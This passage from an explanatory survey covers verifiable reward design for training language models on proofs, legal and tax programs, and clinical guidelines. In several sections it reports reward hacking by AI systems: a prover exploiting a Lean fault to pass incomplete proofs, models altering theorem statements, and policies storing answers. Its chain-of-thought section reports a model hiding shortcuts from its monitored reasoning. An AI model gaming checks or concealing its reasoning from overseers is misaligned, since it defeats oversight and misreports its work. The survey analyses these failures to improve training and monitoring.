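A checker can also accept a proof with missing parts. Lean users can mark an unfinished part of a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean normally flags. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), Ren and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0. Under certain conditions, a tactic that searches the library for a usable result left a gap without inserting `sorry`, and the incomplete proof compiled. The faulty interface that Kripner and Straka found had a similar effect.

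A model can also make a proof easier by changing the statement, as GPT-5 did in Kim and colleagues' experiments even without training on such a reward. A trainer can block the simplest version of this by storing the theorem separately and attaching the model's proof to the stored copy. If the model also writes the theorem, as in autoformalization, the trainer has no trusted copy to compare it with.

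These cases need different defences. Rechecking a finished proof with the kernel in a clean installation catches faults in the interface or a tactic. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes placeholders and added assumptions. Neither measure would catch a list of trains or a constant in a Prolog program, because in those cases the software works as designed but the designers required too little.

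Developers can look for such gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many deliberately flawed responses to see which it accepts. The faults it considers include code checkers that run only the tests visible to the model, or that accept printed output as evidence that a function works. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also offers an audit for identifying dangerous checkers before training. Submitting the `answer(10)` program to Mellgren and colleagues' structure score would have exposed its weakness in seconds. An audit covers only the kinds of flawed response its designers think to try, and a policy that samples hundreds of thousands of responses will produce others.

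The reward curve is a poor guide to correctness during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives conditions under which the reward rises while the share of correct responses falls. It also proves that the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted responses. For example, a log of 1,000 accepted responses looks the same whether all of them were correct or 200 were wrong, because the checker gave them all the same verdict. Detecting the errors requires outside information, so the paper proposes auditing a sample of responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. This reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple learning problems with one decision per situation.

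Auditing the Prolog model this way would mean reading some of its programs, which is how Mellgren and colleagues discovered the shortcut.

### What happens when training penalises the written reasoning

If a model keeps reasoning in English, a trainer might be tempted to score the English too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one danger of this from a training run at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid part of the penalty by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of the text.

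Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

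As a rough illustration, take 100 shortcuts at the start and assume that their number rose by the same 26%:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By these numbers, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working.

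In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Factors other than direct penalties also influence what a model writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. As base models improve, they also get better at solving problems without writing any reasoning.

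The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and has seen both changes. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

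*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because that test used explicit instructions, it shows that models can hide content but not how often they do so unprompted.

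### Scoring the proof and leaving the thinking alone

A trainer can score a formal proof without scoring the free-form thinking that precedes it, as PROOF-R1 does with Qwen3-8B. A good argument for doing so is that scoring an English explanation can reward the model for hiding a shortcut, since the explanation may look better without it. Scoring the proof rewards completeness, because if a necessary step is missing, the conclusion usually no longer follows from the cited formulas and the proof fails. If the model has found a fault in the checker, it may also mention the fault in its unpenalised thinking, and a developer who reads this can repair the checker.

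The separation is incomplete, however. Both kinds of text come from the same parameters, so training on the proofs can also change how the model reasons. In methods that give the whole response one score, such as PRoSFI, the update also directly reinforces whatever free-form reasoning tends to precede a passing proof, even if no grader has read it. Unlike the accident at Google, this gives the model no direct reason to hide a shortcut, but it doesn't protect the honesty of the reasoning either.

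It also leaves open whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Mellgren and colleagues chose Prolog partly because earlier studies had found that a model's English explanations do not always match how it reached its output. Prolog helps when the program contains real rules, because the Prolog engine then derives the answer from them. But the program does not show why the model chose those rules, or why it multiplied rather than divided.

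PROOF-R1 gives less assurance on this point, because the model can reach an answer by a bad argument and then write a valid proof of that answer. The bad argument doesn't have to appear in the model's thinking. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing anything could answer the two-step problem about Hattie's moral courage the same way.

For a mathematical theorem this hardly matters, because a valid proof establishes the theorem however the prover found it. It matters more for predicting how the model will handle the next problem. A verified proof shows that the conclusion about Hattie follows from the stated premises, but not whether the model would have answered differently if she had been called Harry. Testing that requires changing the name and running the model again.

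## Statutes as programs: tax, housing and immigration rules

In the problem about Louise's cakes, a Prolog program needed only the facts in the question and ordinary arithmetic. To work out someone's tax, a program also needs the rules in the tax code. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a program containing both the rules and the facts, and rewarded it when the program gave the right answer.

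The 6,232 tasks call for deontic reasoning, which means working out what a set of rules requires, permits or forbids. Of these, 5,314 are yes/no questions about state housing law. The rest are 376 federal tax problems (100 calculations and 276 claims to confirm or reject), 300 airline baggage calculations and 242 immigration appeals. Each task supplies the relevant rules, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

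### The reward

OpenAI's o3 wrote reference programs for the tasks. Dou and colleagues kept the programs that ran without errors and gave the known answer, and experts checked a sample.

They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in up to three stages. In supervised training, the model imitates the reference programs. In preference training (DPO), it learns to prefer a reference program to one that the untrained model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes five programs for each task and each one earns

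- 1 if its output matches the known answer
- between 0 and 0.2 if it fails to run, depending on how many predicates it shares with the reference program
- 0 if it gives a wrong answer or runs for more than 20 seconds, or if the response contains no Prolog

The trainer uses Dr. GRPO, so a program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

A program that crashes can therefore receive a higher reward than one that runs and gives a wrong answer. Suppose all five programs in a group fail. Three give wrong answers and receive 0. The other two crash but receive 0.1, because half of the predicates in each pair of programs appear in both. The average reward is 0.04, so the crashed programs have an advantage of +0.06 and the others have −0.04. The update then makes the crashing programs more probable. A policy that gets 5% of its programs right produces a group of five failures 77% of the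 time.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per response during reinforcement learning may have done more harm. The reference programs average 945 tokens for tax calculations and 1,236 for the hardest of them, so the model often had too little room for a program of the usual length. The comparison is approximate because the program lengths come from a different tokenizer.

### Results after training

Dou and colleagues held out 251 hard tasks for testing, chosen from those that at least one of three leading models had failed. All rows of the table except the last show results for prompts with worked examples. The figures for tax sums and baggage are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores, which average the model's performance on the two possible answers. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 score of about 50 if both answers were equally common.

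| Training | Tax sums | Baggage | Tax claims | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15.9 | 29.1 | 10.3 | 35.1 |
| Supervised | 1.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Supervised and preference | 4.1 | 58.0 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| Supervised and reinforcement | 5.4 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| All three | 4.8 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 43.0 |
| All three, answering without a program | 6.5 | 0.3 | 59.2 | 54.2 | 28.5 |

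Adding reinforcement learning to the other two stages raised the score for tax claims by 10.9 points and changed the other scores by less than 3. There were only 30 hard tax claims, so the 95% interval for the score of 54.0 runs from about 34 to 74, and even the largest gain could be due to chance. The fully trained model did better on three of the five kinds of task when it skipped Prolog and answered directly.

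Most of the improvement on baggage came from supervised training, but without the worked examples, the fully trained model got every baggage program wrong. One reason may be that the airline's rules are incomplete. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) points out that some passengers get a higher weight allowance for a certain number of bags, but the rules don't specify which bags. In one case, the choice changes the total from $1,019 to $949. The reference answers assume the cheapest choice, which a model can learn from an example but not from the policy.

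### Wrong answers and programs that fail to run

A large share of the errors made by the leading models that Dou and colleagues tested came from programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues don't report this share for the models they trained. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) gives exact counts for 100 tax calculations from SARA, the dataset behind DeonticBench's tax tasks. When o3 wrote both rules and facts, 75 programs gave the right answer, 15 gave a wrong one and 10 gave none. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size as Dou and colleagues' model, the counts were 2, 17 and 81, so a small model's first difficulty is writing a program that runs.

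Dou and colleagues also looked at hard tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was getting a fact wrong, such as someone's filing status. In baggage tasks, it was arithmetic, a category that includes choosing which bags get the allowance.

### A right answer from a wrong rule

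The reward compares only the program's answer with the known one, so it can't detect a program that misstates the law and still gets the answer right. Xiao and Cai found such discrepancies in 20 of 618 reference programs for tax and immigration rules, all of which passed the official scoring. They weren't estimating an error rate, so there may be more.

In one of these cases, Alice supports her father Bob, and the statute grants a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and another for each dependent, so the correct total is $4,000. The reference program omits Alice's own exemption but counts Bob's twice, because it can prove in two ways that he is her dependent. Its total is also $4,000, so the tax is right. If Alice had no dependents, the same program would give her no exemption.

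Another program has to confirm that a couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208. It derives this amount correctly, but its rules for the higher tax brackets leave out the lower income limits, so Prolog can also derive a tax of $5,820 or $964 for the same couple. The program passes because the test checks only whether $7,208 is derivable.

Faulty programs often give the right answer to yes/no questions by accident. One housing task asks whether eviction cases in Michigan start in municipal court. The statute allows this in districts where the district court isn't operating. The published excerpt of the reference program leaves out that condition and lists the municipal court as having jurisdiction, which is enough to give the expected "yes". If a policy wrote five faulty programs whose answers were as random as coin tosses, at least one would match the known answer 97% of the time,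 and the update would reinforce that program.

Scoring programs can also reject right answers. The scorer for the version of SARA in the LegalBench collection deletes decimal points before it reads a number, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. A policy trained with this scorer would learn to leave out the cents. When Xiao and Cai corrected the error and rescored existing responses from three models, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each model.

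### Later scores

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, June 2026) revisits the hard tasks without requiring Prolog. The model gets the statute as a file, searches it with command-line tools, and can run Python to do arithmetic. In one such set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy on hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 34% to 11%.

The paper concludes that the tools help frontier models and harm open ones, but the full results that Dou and colleagues list online include an exception. With the tools, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, improved from 52.8% to 77.1%, the highest score for these sums. However, it got every baggage problem wrong with the same tools.

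Models from autumn 2026 do much better on a related task. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into Lean, used as an ordinary programming language. GPT-6 got 38% of test returns entirely right when it did the calculations itself. A program it wrote in one pass got 95% right, and this rose to 100% after GPT-6 revised the program using the results of running it. The two approaches seem to have been tested on slightly different numbers of returns, but that can't explain such a large gap.

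These results involved no reinforcement learning. Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes because they already divide the law into numbered calculations. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, matching a finite set of returns doesn't prove that a program is correct for every taxpayer.

Language models are still worse at finding the relevant law than at calculating. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which asks research questions about US corporate tax, the best overall score in September was 77.64%. The best score for calculations was 87.97%, but no model exceeded 74% on questions about which rules and rulings apply.

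### Rules that experts have already coded

A model can avoid some of these errors if it doesn't have to write the rules. SARA's creators translated its tax sections into Prolog by hand. In one set of experiments, Jurayj and colleagues loaded these rules and asked the model to write only the facts of each case. The prompt also included five similar cases with their expert translations.

| Model | What it writes | Right | Wrong | No answer | Cost per return |
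|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Rules and facts | 2 | 17 | 81 | $490 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Facts only | 42 | 38 | 20 | $4,676 |
| GPT-4.1 | The answer, without a program | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | Facts only, two matching attempts | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | The answer, without a program | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
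| GPT-5 | Rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only, two matching attempts | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

GPT-4.1 got more than twice as many returns right with the expert rules as with its own. Every version with the expert rules also included the five examples, which probably account for some of the improvement.

The approach requires experts to write the law as code first, and it doesn't always beat a strong model working alone. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models answering directly have the highest accuracy on SARA, though it cautions that models may have seen the test during training.

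### The cost of a wrong return

The last column of the table estimates what a tax service would have to charge if it paid for its own mistakes. Jurayj and colleagues base it on US penalties and on the average cost of filing a return:

- If the answer is too high, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is greater, the cost is 20% of the shortfall.
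- A smaller shortfall costs nothing.
- If the system gives no answer, the cost is $270 for filing the return another way.

Suppose the true tax is $20,000. An answer of $23,000 costs $3,000 and an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600, while giving no answer costs $270 per return. A serious error therefore costs much more than abstaining. With the expert rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 40 more returns right, but it also gave 21 more wrong answers, and its cost rose almost tenfold.

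Asking for two matching attempts is a simple way to decide when to abstain. With GPT-4.1, this gave up six right answers but cut the cost from $248 to $40, because it removed errors worth about $23,000 over the 100 returns. With GPT-5, the same test raised the cost. It added five abstentions, or $13.50 per return, and the total rose by exactly that amount, so the errors it removed had cost nothing. (Jurayj and colleagues' text credits the $15.78 result to the two-attempt version, but their table lists it under a single attempt.)

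By this standard, DeonticBench's reward correctly ranks a program that gives no answer above one that gives a wrong answer. But its partial credit depends on the names of predicates, so it doesn't teach the model to abstain when the law or the facts are unclear. The cost formula would also need changes before anyone used it as a reward. If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $15,000 has zero cost, so a policy could reduce the risk of expensive overpayments by understating the tax on every return by a few thousand dollars.

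### Rules with exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala around this pattern. *Catala* (2021) explains that each piece of code corresponds to a paragraph of the law, so a lawyer can compare the two. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) reports that translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala exposed a bug in the government's software.

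A Catala rule has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. The program looks at the exceptions first:

| Exceptions that apply | Is the general condition true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | Doesn't matter | The exception's value |
| Two or more | Doesn't matter | A conflict |
| None | Yes | The general rule's value |
| None | No | A gap |

Heydari and Leowald illustrate this with deadlines in German law. The general rule is that a period triggered by an event, such as the arrival of a letter, begins the next day. Periods that run from a named date are an exception and include that date.

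Suppose a letter arrives on Friday 30 January 2026 and gives its recipient one month to respond. The exception doesn't apply, so the period begins on 31 January. It would end on 30 February, but that date doesn't exist, so another rule moves the deadline to the last day of the month, 28 February. That is a Saturday, and a further rule extends the deadline to Monday 2 March.

If the legislature added a second exception that overlapped with the first, a program that gave neither priority would report a conflict in the cases covered by both. A gap would appear if the general rule required an event that had not occurred and no exception applied.

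An ambiguity in Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home, shows the limits of this mechanism. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a husband who has lived in his house for years and a wife who has lived there for one. When her job moves and they sell early, the law reduces the limit on their exemption, but its wording ("the dollar limitation", "whichever is applicable") doesn't make clear which limit to reduce. The couple's limit is $500,000 on one reading and $375,000 on another ($250,000 for him and half of that for her). A later regulation adopted the second reading.

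A Catala program would report this conflict only if its author had noticed both readings and coded them without giving either priority. If the author had noticed only one, the program would return a value without reporting a conflict. Yadamsuren and colleagues' Prolog program detected the inconsistency because they had coded both readings, which the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified.

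### A proposed reward for coding the law

Heydari and Leowald propose to train a model that translates legal texts into an extended version of Catala, with additions for dates and for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A checker would test each translation and give one of three rewards:

- full marks if every operation applies to the right kind of object (a date, say, rather than a sum of money) and the program passes its tests
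- partial credit if it passes the first check but fails the tests
- nothing if it fails the first check

The tests would come from legal commentaries and their worked examples. A solver such as Z3 would also search for inputs that break general constraints, for example by putting a deadline before the event. The trainer would then update the model with GRPO.

Heydari and Leowald have not tested their proposal by training a model or comparing the design with an existing system. They cite an experiment in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were valid Catala code, but valid code can still misstate the law. *ArgGYM* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about rules that override one another. Over 200 training steps, a model improved more on puzzles from a separate set when their rules conflicted more.

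A sound checker can still reward a wrong program if its constraints don't rule out the error. Heydari and Leowald therefore go too far when they call the checker's verdict "a perfect reward signal" and argue that a policy can't game it because a sound checker never rewards what it can't certify. Suppose a program ends every one-month period a day early, so that a letter of 10 March produces a deadline of 9 April instead of 10 April. The program still satisfies the constraint that the deadline must fall after the event. A worked example would expose the error, but a policy could satisfy a small set of worked examples by storing their answers, as the Prolog model stored 10 for Louise's cakes.

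They acknowledge that the checker can't guarantee the code states the law correctly, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. Software could generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs to test every exception, though someone would still have to know the right answers. Lawyers could read the code beside the statute, paragraph by paragraph. The model could also translate the code back into ordinary language for comparison, though this check can miss errors.

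### No vehicles in the park

Some legal questions have no agreed answer to test against. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the way legal language leaves such doubtful cases unsettled.

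Heydari and Leowald's checker can prove that a deadline or tax sum follows from the rules as coded. For a question that calls for judgement, it can check only the structure of the argument.

Their example of the second kind is whether the US Congress has the power to regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states. The test they code has five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate trade is too remote. The model labels each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and gives a reason for each label. The checker confirms that the model covered all five factors in the right order and that the labels don't contradict each other, but it can't verify whether the activity is economic. If this check were the reward, a policy could probably earn it by marking every factor neutral and adding a vague sentence to each.

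DeonticBench's immigration appeals pose the same problem. In one, the question is whether someone who posted a bond for a foreign national committed a "substantial violation" by failing to bring the foreign national to the authorities. Under the law, the answer depends on the extent of the violation, whether it was deliberate and whether the person who posted the bond acted in good faith. The reference program reduces the extent of the violation to a single line, which counts any failure to produce the foreign national as significant. The program gives the known answer, "dismissed", but that line assumes the judgement at issue in the case.

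### Whether precedent settles the open cases

Heydari and Leowald reply that courts steadily reduce the number of open cases. They use the philosopher John Horty's account, in which a court ranks the reasons on either side whenever it decides a case. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, although people ride them for fun. That court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must ban a motorised scooter that poses the same danger. It must allow a child's tricycle, since no reason for a ban applies. For an ambulance there is a new reason, emergency use, so the court may decide either way, and its decision then binds later courts.

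A checker could apply such a ranking mechanically, but someone would still have to judge whether a slow electric scooter poses "the same danger" as a moped. Heydari and Leowald accept that much legal reasoning will remain unresolved until programs describe the facts of cases in enough detail.

Other critics deny that law is a system of rules. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that judges' moral and political views, and even their prejudices, had shaped the law more than logic had. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that finding the law means interpreting legal practice in the way that best justifies it. On his view, a list of rules leaves out the values that give the rules their meaning.

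Heydari and Leowald reply to Holmes that a rule can be coded regardless of what led judges to adopt it. They reply to Dworkin that interpretation can guide what to code. For example, a commitment to individual rights is a reason to represent people individually rather than as groups. Both replies work best for settled law. They help less when the two sides disagree about the interpretation, because the trainer has to choose an interpretation before the checker can reward anything.

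Even settled law can change. One of Heydari and Leowald's examples concerns whether a dredge, a floating machine that digs up the seabed, is legally a vessel. An appeals court had earlier ruled that a similar construction platform was not a vessel, and it treated that ruling as settling the question for the dredge. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005, holding that the dredge was a vessel. A checker that encoded the earlier ruling would have rewarded the answer that the Supreme Court rejected.

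## Clinical guidelines compiled into code

A clinical guideline has much the same form as a statute: if a patient meets certain conditions, the clinician should take a certain action. In DeonticBench, the model had to write the rules as a program itself. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepared the programs before training and used them to generate questions and mark the answers. The trained model, also called MedGuideX, answers in ordinary language.

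### From documents to functions

Shen and colleagues started with an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents. They kept only those from two US sources, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the PubMed database, and dropped duplicates and incomplete documents. The language model GPT-5.4 then did most of the conversion into code.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Select the documents | 841 documents |
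| Split them into passages | 3,127 passages |
| Extract possible recommendations | 4,750 recommendations |
| Discard near-duplicates and those without a clear condition and action | 3,796 recommendations |
| Turn each one into a decision tree and check it | 2,800 trees |
| Compile the trees into Python and test them | 2,793 functions |

A decision tree is a series of questions about the patient, such as whether the patient is at least 65, that leads to a recommendation. GPT-5.4 wrote the trees and checked that their conditions were clear, that every branch ended in an output and that the guideline supported every variable. A conventional program then converted each tree into a Python function, and further automatic tests confirmed that the function ran and agreed with its tree.

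About 41% of the extracted recommendations were dropped during processing. Those that leave room for clinical judgement were probably the most likely to be dropped, because they are hard to express as a condition and an action. Shen and colleagues also took at most four passages from each document and two recommendations from each passage, so no guideline could contribute more than eight, however long it was.

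### One rule and two patients

Shen and colleagues give "age ≥ 65" and "eGFR < 30" as examples of conditions. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse. A made-up dosing rule could combine the two conditions like this:

```
def dose(is_65_or_over, egfr):
    if is_65_or_over:
        if egfr < 30: return "avoid the drug"
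        return "half dose"
    if egfr < 30: return "half dose"
    return "full dose"
```

For a 70-year-old, the function returns "half dose" at an eGFR of 45 and "avoid the drug" at an eGFR of 25.

An ordinary training question gives all the facts about a patient and asks for the recommendation. In the released training data, the question also includes the function, so the model practises applying a rule rather than remembering one.

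The second kind of question, which Shen and colleagues call counterfactual, hides one of the facts. It might say that a patient has an eGFR of 45 and should take half the dose, without saying whether the patient is at least 65. It then asks what the recommendation would be if the eGFR were 25. The model has to work in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden value. The patient must be 65 or over, because a younger patient with an eGFR of 45 would get the full dose.
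2. Change the eGFR to 25 and keep the inferred age.
3. Predict the new recommendation, which is to avoid the drug.

A model that skipped the first step could easily answer "half dose", which would be right for a younger patient.

Shen and colleagues generated 4,963 ordinary questions and 5,028 counterfactual ones. They chose the patients so that the ordinary questions covered every condition in a tree, and kept only the counterfactual questions that changed the function's output. GPT-5.4 explained each answer based on the function's execution.

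### What each reward checks

Shen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate these explanations, using an equal mixture of the two kinds of question. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling 24 responses to each question. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other response gets 1 if it passes the check for that kind of question and 0 if it fails.

For an ordinary question, the check compares the final recommendation with the function's output and ignores the reasoning behind it. The made-up rule gives "half dose" both for older patients with adequate kidney function and for younger patients with poor kidney function. A response could therefore say that the 70-year-old's kidneys are too weak for the full dose and still earn a reward of 1, even though an eGFR of 45 is above the limit.

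For a counterfactual question, a response has to pass three checks:

- The inferred value is the one Shen and colleagues used to generate the question.
- When the function runs on the original patient with the inferred value, it returns the original recommendation.
- The predicted recommendation matches the function's output for the changed patient.

The second check is redundant because the value used to generate the question always reproduces the original recommendation. It would be more useful without the first check, since it would then accept any value that fits the facts. The combined reward is too strict. In 1,123 of the 4,623 questions with a yes/no hidden value, both values fit the facts and lead to the same new recommendation. A response that gives the value not used to generate the question earns no reward, even though its inference is reasonable and its final answer is right.

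Some questions have no single right answer. One function recommends action when the number of patients in an intensive care unit reaches three times the unit's usual capacity. If no action is needed at 30 patients, the usual capacity could be 12 or 13. At 36 patients, the unit needs to act if its capacity is 12 but not if it is 13, and the question doesn't include enough information to tell which is correct.

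The final version of MedGuideX avoids these problems by using only ordinary questions during reinforcement learning. Switching to counterfactual questions reduced its gain from 8.7 to 6.0 points on one benchmark and from 6.9 to 5.6 on another, but Shen and colleagues appear to have scored only the final answers in that comparison, so it doesn't test the stricter reward. The counterfactual questions were still useful as examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. Training first on a mixture that included them added 2.5 and 3.2 points on the same benchmarks, compared with reinforcement learning alone.

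### Better diagnoses, with the same gap in the reasoning

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis from published case reports) | 32.66% | 41.36% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 73.21% | 80.13% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (four abdominal conditions, from hospital records) | 81.60% | 85.20% |
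| ER-Reason (emergency department diagnosis) | 25.70% | 28.70% |
| Average | 53.29% | 58.85% |

These tests don't include a guideline, so the training helped with more than the task it taught. Training on the text of the guidelines alone lowered the average by 4.8 points. Shen and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode for the tests and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so the gain might be smaller for a model that reasons at length.

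Most of the improvement remains without running code. In a control called Direct QA, GPT-5.4 answered the same training questions by reading the guideline, and the student model learned from those answers. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 points on MedCaseReasoning and 5.6 on MedQA, compared with 8.7 and 6.9 for MedGuideX. Answers produced by running code had a small but consistent advantage, doing better in all 15 training schedules that Shen and colleagues compared.

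In a separate test, the models had to apply guidelines absent from the training data. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases and two variants of each, one that changed the recommended action and one that didn't. It also wrote the reference answers. Each model received the guideline passage and all the relevant facts. Two language models judged whether each response identified the decisive facts and applied the right rule to reach a correct action.

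| Model | Correct action | Correct before and after a change of action | Correct action with a sound written path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 35% | 50.2–51.8% |
| Direct QA | 64.3% | 41% | 55.3–55.7% |
| MedGuideX | 68.3% | 51% | 58.9–60.1% |

MedGuideX's four-point lead over Direct QA in the first column is 12 of 300 cases, and its lead in the second is 10 of 100 pairs. Both columns measure agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol rather than with clinicians.

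The last column shows the effect of a reward that ignores the path. Depending on the judge, 12 to 15% of the untrained model's correct actions lacked a sound written path, compared with 12 to 14% of MedGuideX's. Training made the model choose the right action more often, but its right actions were no better supported. The path scores seem reasonably reliable, since a medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 verdicts from one of the judges.

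Two physicians also compared MedGuideX's explanations with those of GPT-5.0, without knowing which was which. Across four criteria, they preferred MedGuideX 93 times and GPT-5.0 28 times, with 39 ties. The gap was largest for completeness (36 to 3), while conciseness was almost even (17 to 16). But Shen and colleagues had selected the 30 cases to favour MedGuideX. In every case, its explanation covered at least as many of the reference steps as GPT-5.0's and was at least 500 characters long. The result therefore doesn't show how the two models compare on typical cases.

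### Rewarding the decision path

Shen and colleagues tried rewarding the path as well as the action, using a language model to judge whether the reasoning was consistent with the guideline. The average score on the four benchmarks fell from 58.85% to 56.15%.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, had more success with a method called GUIDER. Its main training data are cancer questions, each with an annotated path through a guideline. The model writes a short list of decision steps and then its answer, and earns

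reward = answer score × (1 + 0.2 × path score)

The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a good path to a wrong answer receives no reward. Shen and colleagues added their judge's score whether or not the answer was right, which may be one reason that score did harm.

A path reward can also penalise good reasoning that differs from the reference. In Bhatt and Zitnik's example, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Brazilian Society of Cardiology support the same advice about when to use a blood test for heart damage, but through different steps. GUIDER therefore has the model write four candidate paths under a separate prompt and compares the path in each response with all four. Candidates that cover more of the annotated path have more influence on the score.

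The path score matters most on easy questions. Suppose four responses are all correct, with path scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Their rewards are 1.10, 1.06, 1.04 and 1.00, which GRPO converts into advantages of about +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns small differences between paths into a strong training signal. A reward for the answer alone would give no signal here, because all four responses would receive the same reward.

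With Qwen3-14B, GUIDER improved both accuracy and adherence to the guideline, as judged by GPT-5.4:

| Training | Accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Answers and one reference path | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER with one candidate path | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| GUIDER with four candidate paths | 82.5 | 73.5 |

GUIDER measures agreement by the share of words that two paths have in common, whereas MedGuideX executes rules. GUIDER first removes common words and anything of one or two characters, which includes most ages and many test results. As a result, "eGFR 45" and "eGFR 25" count as identical, as do "stage II" and "stage IV", which is a serious weakness in a method trained on cancer guidelines. The score also limits how much variety the four candidates add. If the annotated path followed NICE, a candidate that took the Brazilian route would contain few of its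 words and so have little influence.

Other medical rewards compare a response with a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by relations such as "causes" or "treats". *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract such a graph from the response, then compares it with a reference graph for the case. *Lung-R1* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a correct diagnosis, claims that a graph of lung disease supports, and valid links between those claims. Its reinforcement learning stage raised the diagnosis score only from 4.3575 to 4.3583 out of 5. Graph-based rewards can penalise an unsupported claim, but they don't run rules to determine what should happen when an eGFR falls from 45 to 25.

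### Running the rules at the point of use

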